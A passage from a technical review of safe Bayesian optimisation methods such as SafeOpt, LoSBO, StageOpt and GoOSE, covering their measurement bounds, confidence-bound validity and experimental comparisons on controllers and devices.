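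The factor of 101 can also be removed. The stage-by-stage proof in effect restarts its count whenever the set grows, although earlier measurements remain useful. Over a whole run, the squared widths of the intervals at the measured choices add up to at most Cβγ. In *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024), the learner measures only at certified points where the uncertainty is at least ε. Each measurement adds at least ε² to this sum, so there are at most Cβγ/ε² measurements, however often the set grows. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of this form for learning how a system moves. For a planning horizon of one step, the bound has the same constant C and does not include |R|.

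The same reasoning works for SafeOpt. When its widest candidate is narrower than ε, the next round must certify something new unless exploration is complete. That can happen at most |R| times, so adding |R| to the count is enough. The table shows both ways of counting for three published choices of β, and omits this small addition.

| Source of β | √β | Measurements, stage by stage | Measurements, whole run |
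|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, 2015 | about 10,000 | 2 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10¹¹ |
| SafeOpt-MC | 2.5 | 1.1 million | 11,000 |
| Prajapat's dynamics learning, 2025 | 6.1 | 6.5 million | 64,000 |

An even simpler count gives a lower bound here. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) bounds the number of readings a single choice needs before its uncertainty falls below ε, including readings from earlier stages. With √β = 2.5, 25 readings of one choice narrow its interval to 0.1. SafeOpt does not return to that choice while a candidate with a wider interval remains, so 100 choices need at most 2,500 readings, plus up to 100 rounds in which the set grows. The theorem's 1.1 million is about 400 times too high for this example, even with the same confidence bounds.

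### What the gap shows

The theorem gives a number of measurements that is always enough under its assumptions. It does not estimate how many a typical run needs, so a run that succeeds after 300 measurements does not contradict it.

The gap shows that the experiments cannot have followed the theorem exactly. With the original β and the numbers above, a learner would have to measure its first safe choice about 500,000 times before the lower bound came within 0.5 of the estimate. In a run of 100 measurements, the safe region would hardly expand. Experimenters get useful growth by using much narrower bounds, but whether those bounds still contain the true function is a separate question.

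The short experiments also do not prove that a few hundred measurements are generally enough. The synthetic functions, for example, had only two inputs. For an engineer who can make only 30 flights, the theorem gives no useful assurance that the result is close to the best reachable one. The engineer has to judge that from the widths of the remaining intervals.

The bound for changing conditions is loose in another way. Berkenkamp and colleagues extend their theorem to contexts, such as the quadrotor's speed, and count the measurements needed in each. Data from other contexts increase β, which raises the bound, but the theorem does not account for how much flights at one speed help certify settings for another.

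### Lower bounds

A better proof can lower the limit only so far, because some problems are hard for every algorithm. Prajapat and colleagues prove lower bounds for two common kernels. The squared-exponential kernel, used in the stimulator example, describes very smooth functions. The Matérn kernel, used for the quadrotor, allows rougher ones, and its parameter ν sets how smooth they are. Any algorithm that reaches accuracy ε with high probability needs at least a constant multiple of

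(σ²/ε²) · (log(B/ε))^(d/2) measurements for the squared-exponential kernel, and

(σ²/ε²) · (B/ε)^(d/ν) measurements for the Matérn kernel,

where d is the number of state variables and ε is small compared with B.

Because the constants are unknown, we cannot use these formulas to determine whether 300 measurements is close to the minimum for a particular device. They do show how the number of measurements grows. If B = 1 and we improve the accuracy from 0.1 to 0.01, the lower bound in two dimensions rises by a factor of 200 for the squared-exponential kernel and about 2,150 for the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, the value used for the quadrotor. In six dimensions the factors are 800 and one million. Learning a rough function in many dimensions therefore takes many measurements with any method.

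For the squared-exponential kernel, Prajapat and colleagues compare this with an upper bound for their own algorithm, SageDynX, which plans under unknown dynamics. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the upper bound is

(1/ε²) · (log(1/ε))^(2d).

This bound differs from the lower bound only in the exponent of the logarithm, which is 2d instead of d/2, and the paper concludes that the algorithm's exploration is close to optimal for such kernels. The two bounds agree well in low dimensions, but the agreement weakens quickly as the dimension grows. At ε = 0.01, they differ by a factor of about 100 in two dimensions and about 930,000 in six. The paper reports a larger gap for the Matérn kernel.

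The lower bounds come from ordinary bandit optimisation, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and receives a noisy reward. Prajapat and colleagues treat this as a special case of their problem, in which the next state depends only on the chosen action and the reward is the state itself. An algorithm for the general problem therefore needs at least as many measurements as the bandit problem, for which Scarlett and others proved lower bounds in 2017. These bounds come entirely from noise and the variety of possible functions. They would also apply to an algorithm free to try unsafe options, so they don't show how many extra measurements safety requires.

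The 15-setting device illustrates how many extra measurements safety could require. An unconstrained learner can try setting 3.5 immediately, but a safe learner must first show that setting 2.0, with its value of 0.3, is above 0.25. This takes about 16 readings if the noise is 0.1, the bounds are two standard deviations wide on each side and neighbouring settings provide no information. If the value were 0.26, it would take about 400. The number of readings increases as the margin above 0.25 shrinks, and a lower bound for safe exploration would have to include cases where that margin is small.

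### The cost of more dimensions

Extra parameters also increase the computation between trials, even when the number of trials stays the same. SafeOpt needs a fine grid because it can certify a neighbour of x only if that neighbour lies within (f(x) − ε − h)/L of x, a distance that shrinks as f(x) approaches the threshold. The example device got stuck with settings 0.5 apart and succeeded with settings 0.25 apart. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of grid points by 4 for two parameters and by 64 for six. |R| grows by about the same factor, and so does the original theorem's limit, although the function is no harder to learn.

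Most of the computing time is spent identifying expanders, because testing each candidate with an imaginary reading requires a new model. Zagorowska, Balta and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient sample selection for safe learning*, measured how the number of grid points affected time and error when tuning three gains of a simulated ball-screw drive, a motor that moves a platform along a screw. SafeOpt finished in 4 seconds with 10 grid points and reached an error score of 10.2, while with 2,500 points it took 56 seconds and reached 4.3. Even 2,500 points allow fewer than 14 values for each gain.

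The alternative removes the grid and uses a numerical solver to choose the next trial. One search looks for the possible maximiser with the widest interval. Another looks for a pair of points, one certified and one not, where an optimistic reading at the certified point would certify the other. The solver uses pattern search, which tests a few points around the current one, then doubles its step if it finds an improvement and halves it otherwise. With suitable settings, this took 17 seconds and reached a score of 3.4.

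A local search is faster, but it may miss the widest candidate, which SafeOpt's theorem relies on measuring, or fail to find an expander that exists. The 2022 paper leaves the solver's effect on convergence and on the safety guarantee to future work.

Zagorowska, König and colleagues found in *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) that the result can depend heavily on where the solver starts. Their version samples points from the search space and pairs each certified sample with the nearest uncertified one, so that the search for expanders begins near the edge of the region. In one series of simulations, the final certified set covered 31% of the search space with 100 samples but only 0.3% with 700, because the denser samples gave starting points closer to the seed set and the search stayed near it. Both runs still chose the same gains. In another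 series, a run with 300 samples stopped after two rounds with a score of 20, while the others reached 5.7.

They also tuned four gains on a real positioning stage built for sub-micrometre precision. Both versions of SafeOpt took about 10 seconds per trial at first. The grid version slowed to 20 minutes per trial, and they stopped it after 50 trials. They ran the grid-free version and GoOSE, a method that limits the use of expanders, for 100 trials each. They then tested the final gains at ten positions on the stage.

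| Method | Tuning time (minutes) | Average position error (scaled) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt on a grid | 253 | 137 |
| SafeOpt without a grid | 37 | 23 |
| GoOSE | 18 | 32 |
| Built-in automatic tuner | 2 | 53 |

SafeOpt on a grid did worse than the machine's own tuner, which needed only two minutes. Without the grid, SafeOpt was the most accurate of the four. It also beat GoOSE, though it took twice the computing time. The paper attributes its advantage over GoOSE to the wider exploration that expanders provide.

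In 2017, Duivenvoorden and others had already replaced the grid with a particle swarm, a population of candidate settings that move through the search space guided by the best ones found so far. According to Zagorowska and colleagues, this variant keeps the Gaussian process's confidence intervals but changes the rule for choosing the next trial, and it needs extra adjustments before the swarm performs well. It avoids listing every grid point, but the swarm is not guaranteed to find the most informative safe trial.

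Kirschner and others proposed a line-search variant in 2019 that searches along one line through the search space at a time. A hundred points per line are enough for a fine search, whatever the number of parameters. But the learner overlooks expanders that lie off the line. If the only safe way forward runs in another direction, the region cannot grow that way until a later line happens to follow it.

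These variants reduce the computation, but the learner still needs a model that can make predictions across many dimensions from few measurements. Berkenkamp and colleagues describe choosing a suitable Gaussian process in high dimensions as a separate difficulty. Simple models can work surprisingly well when there is no safety constraint. In *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) used linear kernels to match the best existing methods on tasks with 60 to 6,000 dimensions, after a geometric transformation that keeps the search from running to the edges of the space. A linear model has only one slope to estimate per parameter, so it needs far less data than a flexible one. In ordinary optimisation, the model only has to be good enough to find good trials, and a poor trial wastes one measurement. Safe exploration also requires the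 model's confidence bounds to be right at every point the learner tries, and a linear model of a curved safety function may certify an unsafe setting.

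## Whether the confidence bounds hold in practice

SafeOpt is safe only if its confidence bounds hold, and theory gives values of β large enough to ensure this. But with those values a learner may be unable to certify anything beyond its seed set, so most experimenters have fixed β at a constant and given up the guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues list implementations with β = 2, 3 and 4, and they know of none before their own that used a proven value. Experimenters cannot find a good constant by trial and error, because they discover that β is too small only after the learner has tried something unsafe.

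### A tighter formula for β

In the earlier numerical example, the 2015 theorem's bounds extended about 10,000 standard deviations on each side of the estimate, and Chowdhury and Gopalan's later formula reduced this to about 2.5. Both formulas depend on the information gain γ, which is a worst case over all possible sets of measurements and can be difficult to calculate.

A still tighter formula replaces γ with a quantity that the learner can compute from its own trials. If β is the number that multiplies the standard deviation and B is an upper limit on the RKHS norm of f, the formula is

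β = B + (R/√v) √(log det(I + K/v) + 2 log(1/δ)).

R describes the size of the noise. It can be the standard deviation for normal noise or the largest possible error for bounded noise. K and v are the Gaussian process's kernel matrix and noise variance, with v at most 1 here. Half of the log-determinant is the information the actual measurements provide, which is never more than γ. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe published a bound of this form in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021), although a 2012 doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori had already implied it. Work on tighter bounds continues with *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025), which presents another one for Gaussian noise.

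Even the computable formula can stop exploration. In the six-setting stimulator example, a reading of 1.5 at setting 0 certified setting 1 when β was 2. With B = 2 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives β = 5.3, which lowers the bound at setting 1 from 0.35 to −1.21, so setting 1 is no longer certified. Repeating the trial does not help, because no matter how many times setting 0 gives 1.5, the Gaussian process certifies setting 1 only if β is below 2.82, and the formula's β grows with every reading.

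Yet setting 1 is provably safe under the same assumptions, because a function with a norm of at most 2 and a value of 1.5 at setting 0 cannot fall below 0.70 at setting 1. The formula is too loose to show this. The original SafeOpt could still certify setting 1 if it had a Lipschitz constant of 1, because it would then need a tight bound only at setting 0, but the popular version without a Lipschitz constant could not.

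### How often β = 2 fails

Bounds set two standard deviations either side of the mean cover about 95% of a normal distribution at a single point, but SafeOpt's bounds must hold at all points at once.

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the bounds without running SafeOpt. They generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10, and for each function 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings. They fitted a Gaussian process to each data set, using the kernel that had generated the function, and checked on a fine grid whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the estimate. On average, a function left the bounds in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the bounds must have failed nearly always for some functions and rarely for others.

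A failed bound does harm only if it leads the learner to try an unsafe choice, so in a second test Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt itself, with β = 2. They set the threshold slightly below the function's average value, so that part of the range was unsafe, and gave SafeOpt a Lipschitz constant 10% above the steepest slope. On one test function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs tried at least one unsafe choice. This matches the rate they report for the worst of 100 functions. The average over all 100 was 3.95%.

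The worst case matters because SafeOpt's safety guarantee is meant to cover every function that meets its assumptions, and an engineer has only one device. But these rates do not carry over directly to real devices. A function with norm 10 can reach values as high as 10, while under a model with the usual prior standard deviation of 1, values fall mostly between −2 and 2. The test shows that β = 2 can fail badly even when the kernel is correct, but it does not show how close the quadrotor came to a violation. Fiedler and colleagues conclude from the published successes and the failures they observed that SafeOpt, as used in practice, produces cautious behaviour but does not enforce a hard constraint.

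### Computing β during the run

Their first remedy, Real-β-SafeOpt, changes only β in the algorithm. After every trial it adds the new choice to K, computes the determinant, and uses the resulting β in the confidence intervals. The determinant takes a long time to compute with many measurements, but runs of this kind are usually short. On the function that had caused 2,862 unsafe runs, Real-β-SafeOpt with the correct norm and δ = 0.01 had no unsafe runs in 10,000.

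Fiedler and colleagues also gave it wrong values of B. The table shows the results for all 100 functions. Performance is the value of the recommended choice, scaled so that the safety threshold is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%.

| Method | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
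| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

With the correct B, almost a third of the runs never got started, and doubling B raised this to more than two thirds. With B = 2.5, the average rate of unsafe runs was below the permitted 1%, but the rate for the worst function was 13 times the limit, so someone who looked only at the average would not have noticed that B was too low.

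### Why B is hard to justify

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing an RKHS norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper bound. For many kernels, the norm is a weighted sum over the function's frequencies, but this does not give an engineer a numerical bound. Other methods use exact function values at finitely many points, but these generally give only a lower bound. For example, a value of 1.5 at setting 0 of the stimulator shows that the norm is at least 1.5. A narrow dip between two tried settings could make the norm far larger without changing any reading.

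One response is to estimate the norm during the run. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) do this with statistical guarantees in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, and they tested their algorithm on physics simulators and a real inverted pendulum. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* that such guarantees hold on average over functions from an assumed distribution, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee holds for every function with a norm of at most B.

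The norm also depends on the kernel. The smooth hill 1.5·exp(−x²/8) has a norm of 1.5 under the stimulator's kernel, which has a length scale of 2, and a norm of about 2.8 if the length scale is 2.8. Above 2.83, the hill no longer belongs to the kernel's family of functions, so no finite B is valid. An engineer who overestimates the length scale by just over 40% can therefore lose the guarantee for an ordinary function.

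Fiedler and colleagues tested a larger error by running Real-β-SafeOpt with a Matérn kernel whose length scale was four times the correct value. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. At least one figure must be wrong, because the overall rate cannot exceed the rate for the worst function, but either would be around ten times the permitted 1%. A length scale five times too short made the search less effective. Changing only the kernel family hardly affected performance, so the length scale mattered more in these tests.

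Refitting the length scale during the run is common in ordinary Bayesian optimisation, but the theory for it is still developing. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) offers a partial solution for users who can give a lower and an upper limit for each length scale. It widens the confidence bounds enough to cover every value between those limits. However, it assumes that the function is a random draw from a Gaussian process, and SafeOpt's guarantee does not require this assumption.

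### LoSBO: certifying without the Gaussian process

The second remedy, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), takes the Gaussian process out of the safety test. The user supplies a Lipschitz constant L and an upper limit E on the size of the measurement error. After a reading y at x, LoSBO certifies every choice x′ for which

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

The reading is at most E above the true value, so f(x) is at least y − E. The function can fall by at most L·d(x, x′) between x and x′, so f(x′) is at least y − E − L·d(x, x′), the left-hand side of the inequality. If L and E are valid bounds, every trial is therefore safe with certainty.

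LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to find possible maximisers and expanders and to decide which certified choice to try. A poor kernel or a small β can now waste trials but cannot make a trial unsafe, so users can tune β even mid-run. On the same 100 functions, LoSBO with β = 2 had no violations and a final performance of 90.90%, better than Real-β-SafeOpt with the correct B. Only 0.018% of its runs failed to start.

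The comparison suited LoSBO in one respect, because the measurement error never exceeded 0.01 and LoSBO, which certifies from single readings, cannot average out noise. Fiedler and colleagues also set E to twice the largest possible error. This prevents a safe choice near the threshold from giving a reading below it and possibly triggering a costly emergency stop.

With more noise, that precaution can block exploration. On the 15-setting device described earlier, the learner has to show that setting 2.0, whose value is 0.3, is above 0.25. If errors can be as large as 0.1 and E is 0.2, the highest possible reading is 0.4, and subtracting E leaves a guarantee of only 0.2, so LoSBO can never explore further. A learner that averages its readings needed only about 16 of them. With E = 0.1 and uniform noise, one reading in four at setting 2.0 would be high enough for LoSBO to continue.

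Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore some functions properly, although they saw no such failure in their experiments. SafeOpt's convergence theorem does not cover LoSBO, because the proof relies on the same Gaussian process to select the trials and certify new choices.

LoSBO needs a grid, like SafeOpt, so Fiedler and colleagues also developed a version without one, LoS-GP-UCB. Each reading certifies a ball around the point tried, with radius (y − E − h)/L. The algorithm searches each ball for the point with the highest upper bound, then tries the best of these points. It has no expanders, so in principle it can get stuck like Safe-UCB. In one-dimensional tests it did only slightly worse than LoSBO and better than Real-β-SafeOpt. In tests with two, six and ten dimensions, Fiedler and colleagues compared it only with random search.

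### Is L easier to know?

In all these tests, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%. They did not test LoSBO with an L that was too low. Its record of no violations therefore confirms the proof but is not evidence that engineers can supply a valid L.

If L is set too low, a single reading can certify an unsafe setting. Suppose the threshold on the original eight-setting device were 0.35, which would make setting 2.0 unsafe. The correct L is 0.8. If an engineer believed it was 0.3, one exact reading of 1.0 at setting 0 would certify every setting up to 2.17, including 2.0.

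L has advantages over B. It does not depend on a kernel, and because it is a limit on slope, people who know a machine can discuss whether a value is plausible. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and say that practitioners must judge the assumption case by case.

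Estimating L from trials has the same problem as estimating B. The slopes between tried choices give only a lower limit on L, and every trial used for the estimate must already be safe. Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues also point out that L is usually unknown. The score may drop abruptly when a controller becomes unstable, and then a valid L could be too large for the region to grow, or might not exist.

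### Bounds from simulated noise and functions

Several recent methods obtain their bounds from computer-generated samples. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) does this for the noise, and allows any noise model that a computer can sample from. The computable formula for β requires noise whose extremes are no more common than a normal distribution's, but radar and lidar sensors can produce large errors more often, and the noise may also depend on the setting.

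For each trial, the program draws a batch of simulated errors and records the largest, e_t. It then uses

β = B + c√((e₁² + … + e_t²)/v),

where c is a factor below 1 calculated from K. In the paper's experiments, the program needs 71 simulated errors for the first trial when there is one function to learn, and slightly more for later ones. This provides a noise limit that the real error exceeds at most 10% of the time, with 99.9% confidence that the batch was large enough.

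This generality makes β grow faster. If the largest simulated error is 0.1 in each batch and v = 0.01, the second term is about √t, so after 100 trials β is about B + 10. The paper does not prove that β always grows slowly enough for the algorithm to finish. Users still need to know the RKHS norm.

The experiments provide modest support for the confidence bounds. The method tuned a simulated Franka robot arm for 200 trials without a violation. In a synthetic test with frequent large errors, it stayed safe while a standard algorithm did not, but the experimenters had set the standard algorithm's assumed noise level to only 0.00001. The standard algorithm's failure shows the danger of a wrong noise model more than a weakness of the standard bounds.

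Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues simulate whole functions instead. The user chooses a set of basic shapes and a probability distribution for how strongly each contributes. The program draws many random functions from this model, subtracts simulated noise from the readings, and adjusts each function to fit the result. The lowest and highest values among these functions at each setting become the lower and upper bounds.

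This method needs neither B nor L and can represent functions with sudden jumps. However, it assumes that the true function behaves like another draw from the same model, adjusted to the data in the same way. Tokmak and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong model to future work.

In an example with 1,000 settings, the basic method needed 21,338 simulated functions, although only 41 of them determined the bounds. A refined version draws a smaller batch, counts how many functions determine the bounds, and draws a new batch if there are too many for the required accuracy. It finished with a batch of 674, after drawing 1,877 functions in total.

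Tokmak and colleagues used the refined version to tune two gains of a real rotary pendulum in 20 trials. No trial broke the limits on the angles of the arm and the pendulum, and the final gains greatly reduced the swinging. With the settings used, the theorem guarantees only that each trial has at least a 90% chance of being safe, at 99.9% confidence. If failures were independent, a method that only just met that standard would complete 20 trials without a violation about 12% of the time.

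### Limiting the rate of violations

Another group of methods allows some unsafe trials and controls how often they occur. Zhang, Park and Simeone introduced one of these, Safe-BOCP, in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023). Online conformal prediction adjusts the width of prediction intervals according to how often earlier ones failed. In Safe-BOCP, the user sets a target rate of unsafe trials, such as one in ten, and the algorithm adjusts β to meet it.

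Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, set out the rule. The algorithm keeps a running score a, which it updates after each trial:

a_new = a + η(e − α).

Here e is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η is a step size, and α is the permitted violation rate per trial, which is slightly stricter than the user's target. If α = 0.1, nine safe trials cancel out one violation. The algorithm keeps the score a between 0 and 1 and chooses β so that a fraction of a normal distribution equal to a lies within β standard deviations of the mean. A score of 0.5 gives β = 0.67 and a score of 0.95 gives β = 1.96. At a score of 1, β is infinite, so the algorithm certifies nothing new and returns to choices known to be safe.

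Safe-BOCP's guarantee needs no assumption about the function's smoothness. King's College London reports that in a film-recommendation test, Safe-BOCP kept the share of badly rated films within its target, while SafeOpt did not meet the safety requirement. But Safe-BOCP needs a choice that is always safe to return to, and feedback on whether each trial was unsafe. If that feedback is noisy, the user must know how noisy it is.

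The algorithm narrows its confidence bounds after a series of safe trials. When the score reaches 0, β is also 0, and the algorithm uses its best estimate as the lower bound. The target violation rate cannot be zero. In a run of 30 flights, the lowest rate that allows any violation is 3.3%, or one violation, which might be a crash.

Avery and colleagues extend the method to cases where a treatment counts as safe if it is no more than a set amount worse than an existing one. They can't observe how a patient given the new treatment would have done on the old one, so they predict that outcome from earlier patients. They add a safety margin based on the same predictor's errors on a separate group. If this margin is too small for 1% of patients, they must set the algorithm's target violation rate to about 4% to keep the overall rate below 5%. With four such predictions, the target would have to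 be about 1%.

The prediction is reliable only if the earlier patients resemble the new ones or the experimenters correct properly for the differences. In tests with a chemical reaction simulator and film ratings, the method kept violations below the target. But Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine.

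## Expanding only where the reward may justify it

Valid confidence bounds keep a learner's trials safe, but they do not determine which safe trials are worth making. SafeOpt treats any certified choice that might enlarge the region as an expander, even if the new choices could never earn a good reward. A learner could instead certify everything within reach before looking for the best choice, but this can waste trials on the edges of low-reward regions. It could also expand only towards places that might hold the optimum, but this can stop expansion too early, as happens with Safe-UCB when it judges choices at the edge of the certified set by their reward alone.

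Suppose a device has five settings and separate measures of safety and reward. The safety threshold is 0, L = 1, and settings 2, 3 and 4 are certified. The bounds lie two standard deviations on either side of the estimate.

| Setting | Certified | Safety bounds | Reward bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | −0.8 to 2.0 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| 2 | yes | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| 3 | yes | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
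| 4 | yes | 0.4 to 1.6 | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| 5 | no | −0.6 to 2.2 | 0.8 to 2.0 |

Settings 2 and 4 are both expanders, because a safety value of 1.8 at setting 2 would certify setting 1, and a value of 1.6 at setting 4 would certify setting 5. A learner that wants to know the whole region tries setting 2, whose safety is more uncertain, and SafeOpt-MC does the same. But setting 1 can earn at most 0.7, and setting 3 is already known to earn at least 0.9. A learner that expands only to increase reward tries setting 4, because setting 5 might earn 2.0.

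This saving depends on the reward bounds being correct. If setting 1 really earned 1.8, the reward-directed learner would have no reason to sample near it, while the other learner would take nearby readings that might expose the error.

### StageOpt: certify first, optimise second

Sui and colleagues used StageOpt in 2018 in the stimulation trials with a tetraplegic patient. Its first stage builds the certified set as SafeOpt does, but ignores the possible maximisers and measures the expander with the widest safety interval. This stage ends after a fixed number of trials, or once no expander has an interval wider than ε. The second stage runs GP-UCB inside the certified set, picking the choice with the highest upper bound on reward.

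The separation has practical advantages. StageOpt never compares reward intervals with safety intervals, so unlike SafeOpt-MC, it doesn't need the two functions to have similar scales. A clinic could also use the first stage to ask a patient only about comfort, without measuring each treatment's benefit. The second stage can use a different optimiser, such as the kind used in the stimulation trials, which learns from preferences between pairs of treatments.

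The guarantee is that, with high probability, the expansion stage makes only safe trials and certifies the whole ε-reachable set, and the optimisation stage finds a choice within a chosen accuracy of the best one in that set. With the numbers from the earlier calculation, the theorems allow about 410,000 measurements for expansion and 75,000 for optimisation. The first figure again includes the avoidable factor of 101, so these figures do not show that expansion needs more measurements than optimisation.

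Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt with SafeOpt on random functions over a 25 by 25 grid. They drew 30 combinations of reward and safety functions, and ran each algorithm for 100 trials from each of 10 safe starting points. StageOpt moved to its second stage when the region had not grown for 10 trials, or after 80 trials at the latest. They tested one safety function, three safety functions, and one safety function with preference feedback. StageOpt's region grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's, and StageOpt found a good choice sooner. However, the safety functions varied only a tenth as much as the reward, which favours StageOpt unless SafeOpt's intervals are rescaled, as Berkenkamp and colleagues recommend.

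Full expansion can take hundreds of trials. In the stimulation experiment, the physicians were confident that the algorithm had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 of the 564 trials. Nobody ran a reward-directed algorithm on the same patient, so we cannot tell how many of those trials were unnecessary. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) raises the same concern about ActSafe, a method for sequential decisions that explores without regard to reward and so may perform poorly while it explores.

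### SGP-UCB: explore for a fixed period

*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, by Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, introduces SGP-UCB for users who care about the reward earned during learning as well as the final choice. For the first T′ trials, the algorithm tries choices at random from the seed set. After that, it certifies every choice whose lower safety bound meets the threshold, and tries the certified choice with the highest upper bound on reward. It has no expanders, and it is optimistic only about reward.

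The second phase is the same rule as Safe-UCB, which can get stuck. SGP-UCB avoids this only if the random trials have already certified the optimum. The proof assumes that the optimum x* clears the threshold by a margin, so that g(x*) ≥ h + ε. If the bounds hold, the lower bound at x* is at most 2√β·σ(x*) below the true value. Once this gap is no larger than ε, the lower bound is at least h and x* is certified. From then on the usual analysis of GP-UCB applies. Over T trials, the total regret, meaning the reward lost by not choosing x* every time, is at most

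R_T ≤ B·T′ + √(C·T·β·γ),

where B is here a limit on the difference in reward between any two choices, and C is the same constant as in SafeOpt's theorem. If γ grows slowly enough, the average loss per trial shrinks towards zero.

For this to work, readings inside the seed set must provide enough information about g at x*, which may be far away. If g is linear in d parameters, d independent seed settings are enough, because they determine its slope in every direction. For the squared-exponential kernel, the required number of seed settings grows roughly as (d + log(T/ε))^d. An engineer with one working controller cannot meet that condition. In return, the bound compares the learner with the best choice anywhere that clears the threshold by ε, even if SafeOpt could never reach that choice from its seed set. The analysis also assumes that both functions are random draws from a Gaussian process.

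Amani and colleagues compared SGP-UCB with SafeOpt-MC and StageOpt on 30 random problems, each with 100 choices in two dimensions and 500 trials. SGP-UCB had the lowest regret when the seed set was large, but it did poorly when the set was small. StageOpt did comparatively well with a medium-sized set. Without its random phase, SGP-UCB lost reward at an almost constant rate in every test, which confirms that optimism about reward needs to be combined with some deliberate exploration.

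These results are weaker evidence about how to choose trials than they seem. SGP-UCB certified choices with the Gaussian process, while the two competing methods used a Lipschitz constant and so had smaller reachable sets. In the test with the large seed set, those smaller sets did not contain the optimum used to measure regret. The experiments also ended the random phase when the region had not grown for 20 trials, or after 100 trials, whereas the theorem's T′ would have been at least 73,000 trials with these settings.

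### GoOSE: learn about a choice when the optimiser wants it

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause presented GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration) in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*. GoOSE leaves the search for reward to an ordinary optimiser that does not account for safety, and intervenes only when the optimiser suggests a choice that is not yet certified.

To do this, GoOSE keeps two sets. The first, the pessimistic safe set, is the certified set. GoOSE builds it by applying SafeOpt's rule repeatedly until no more choices can be added. SafeOpt applies the rule only once per round, so it can need many rounds to certify a long chain of choices that GoOSE certifies in one round.

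The optimistic safe set uses upper bounds instead of lower ones. With the threshold at 0, a choice x′ joins it if some x already in the set satisfies

u(x) − L·d(x, x′) − ε ≥ 0.

It contains every choice that the learner could still certify if the unknown safety values are as high as the data allow. Subtracting ε leaves out choices that the learner could certify only by measuring more precisely than the user wants.

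The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. The optimiser suggests a choice from the optimistic set.
2. If the suggestion is in the pessimistic set, GoOSE tries it and gives the result to the optimiser.
3. If not, GoOSE ranks the uncertified choices in the optimistic set by how useful they would be for reaching the suggestion, for instance by the length of the path from each one to it.
4. It takes the highest-ranked target that a single certified choice might certify, and measures the most uncertain of the certified choices that could do so.
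5. It updates both sets and returns to step 3, until the suggestion either becomes certified or drops out of the optimistic set. If it drops out, the optimiser suggests something else.

On the five-setting device with ε = 0.1, GP-UCB suggests setting 5. Only setting 4 could certify it, so GoOSE measures setting 4. If the measurement narrows the safety value there to between 1.1 and 1.3, setting 5 is certified and GoOSE tries it. If the range is instead 0.6 to 0.8, setting 5 drops out of the optimistic set. GP-UCB then suggests only certified settings, so GoOSE never measures setting 2 to learn about setting 1. If the device had a sixth setting and GP-UCB suggested it, GoOSE would first try to certify setting 5 because it is on the way.

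GoOSE does not stop early as Safe-UCB does, because the optimiser can consider promising choices outside the certified set. With high probability every trial is safe, and the number of safety measurements stays within a limit like SafeOpt's, whatever ranking the user picks. In the worst case, GoOSE explores everything and saves no measurements. Apart from those measurements, the optimiser behaves as if it had a fixed safe set from the start. This set contains everything reachable with accuracy ε, and nothing beyond what a learner with exact knowledge could reach. Any guarantee the optimiser has on a fixed set therefore also holds with GoOSE.

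Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE, using GP-UCB as its optimiser, with SafeOpt and StageOpt. They used 40 random functions on a line of 200 points and 10 on a 25 by 25 grid, with β = 3 and no Lipschitz constant. GoOSE's average regret fell faster than that of the other two methods in both tests. Its advantage was greater on the grid, where the certified region has a longer boundary and more of that boundary is irrelevant to the optimum.

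The test favoured GoOSE because the same function measured both reward and safety. A choice at the edge of the safe region therefore has a reward close to the threshold, and average regret counts every such trial as a loss. Those losses would not matter to an engineer who cares only about the final setting. On the positioning stage described earlier, SafeOpt without a grid found better final gains than GoOSE.

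Later methods apply the pair of sets to systems that move from state to state. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* includes a version that stops exploring once it meets its goal. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends goal-directed expansion to environments where actions have random effects.

### Measuring what reveals most about safety elsewhere

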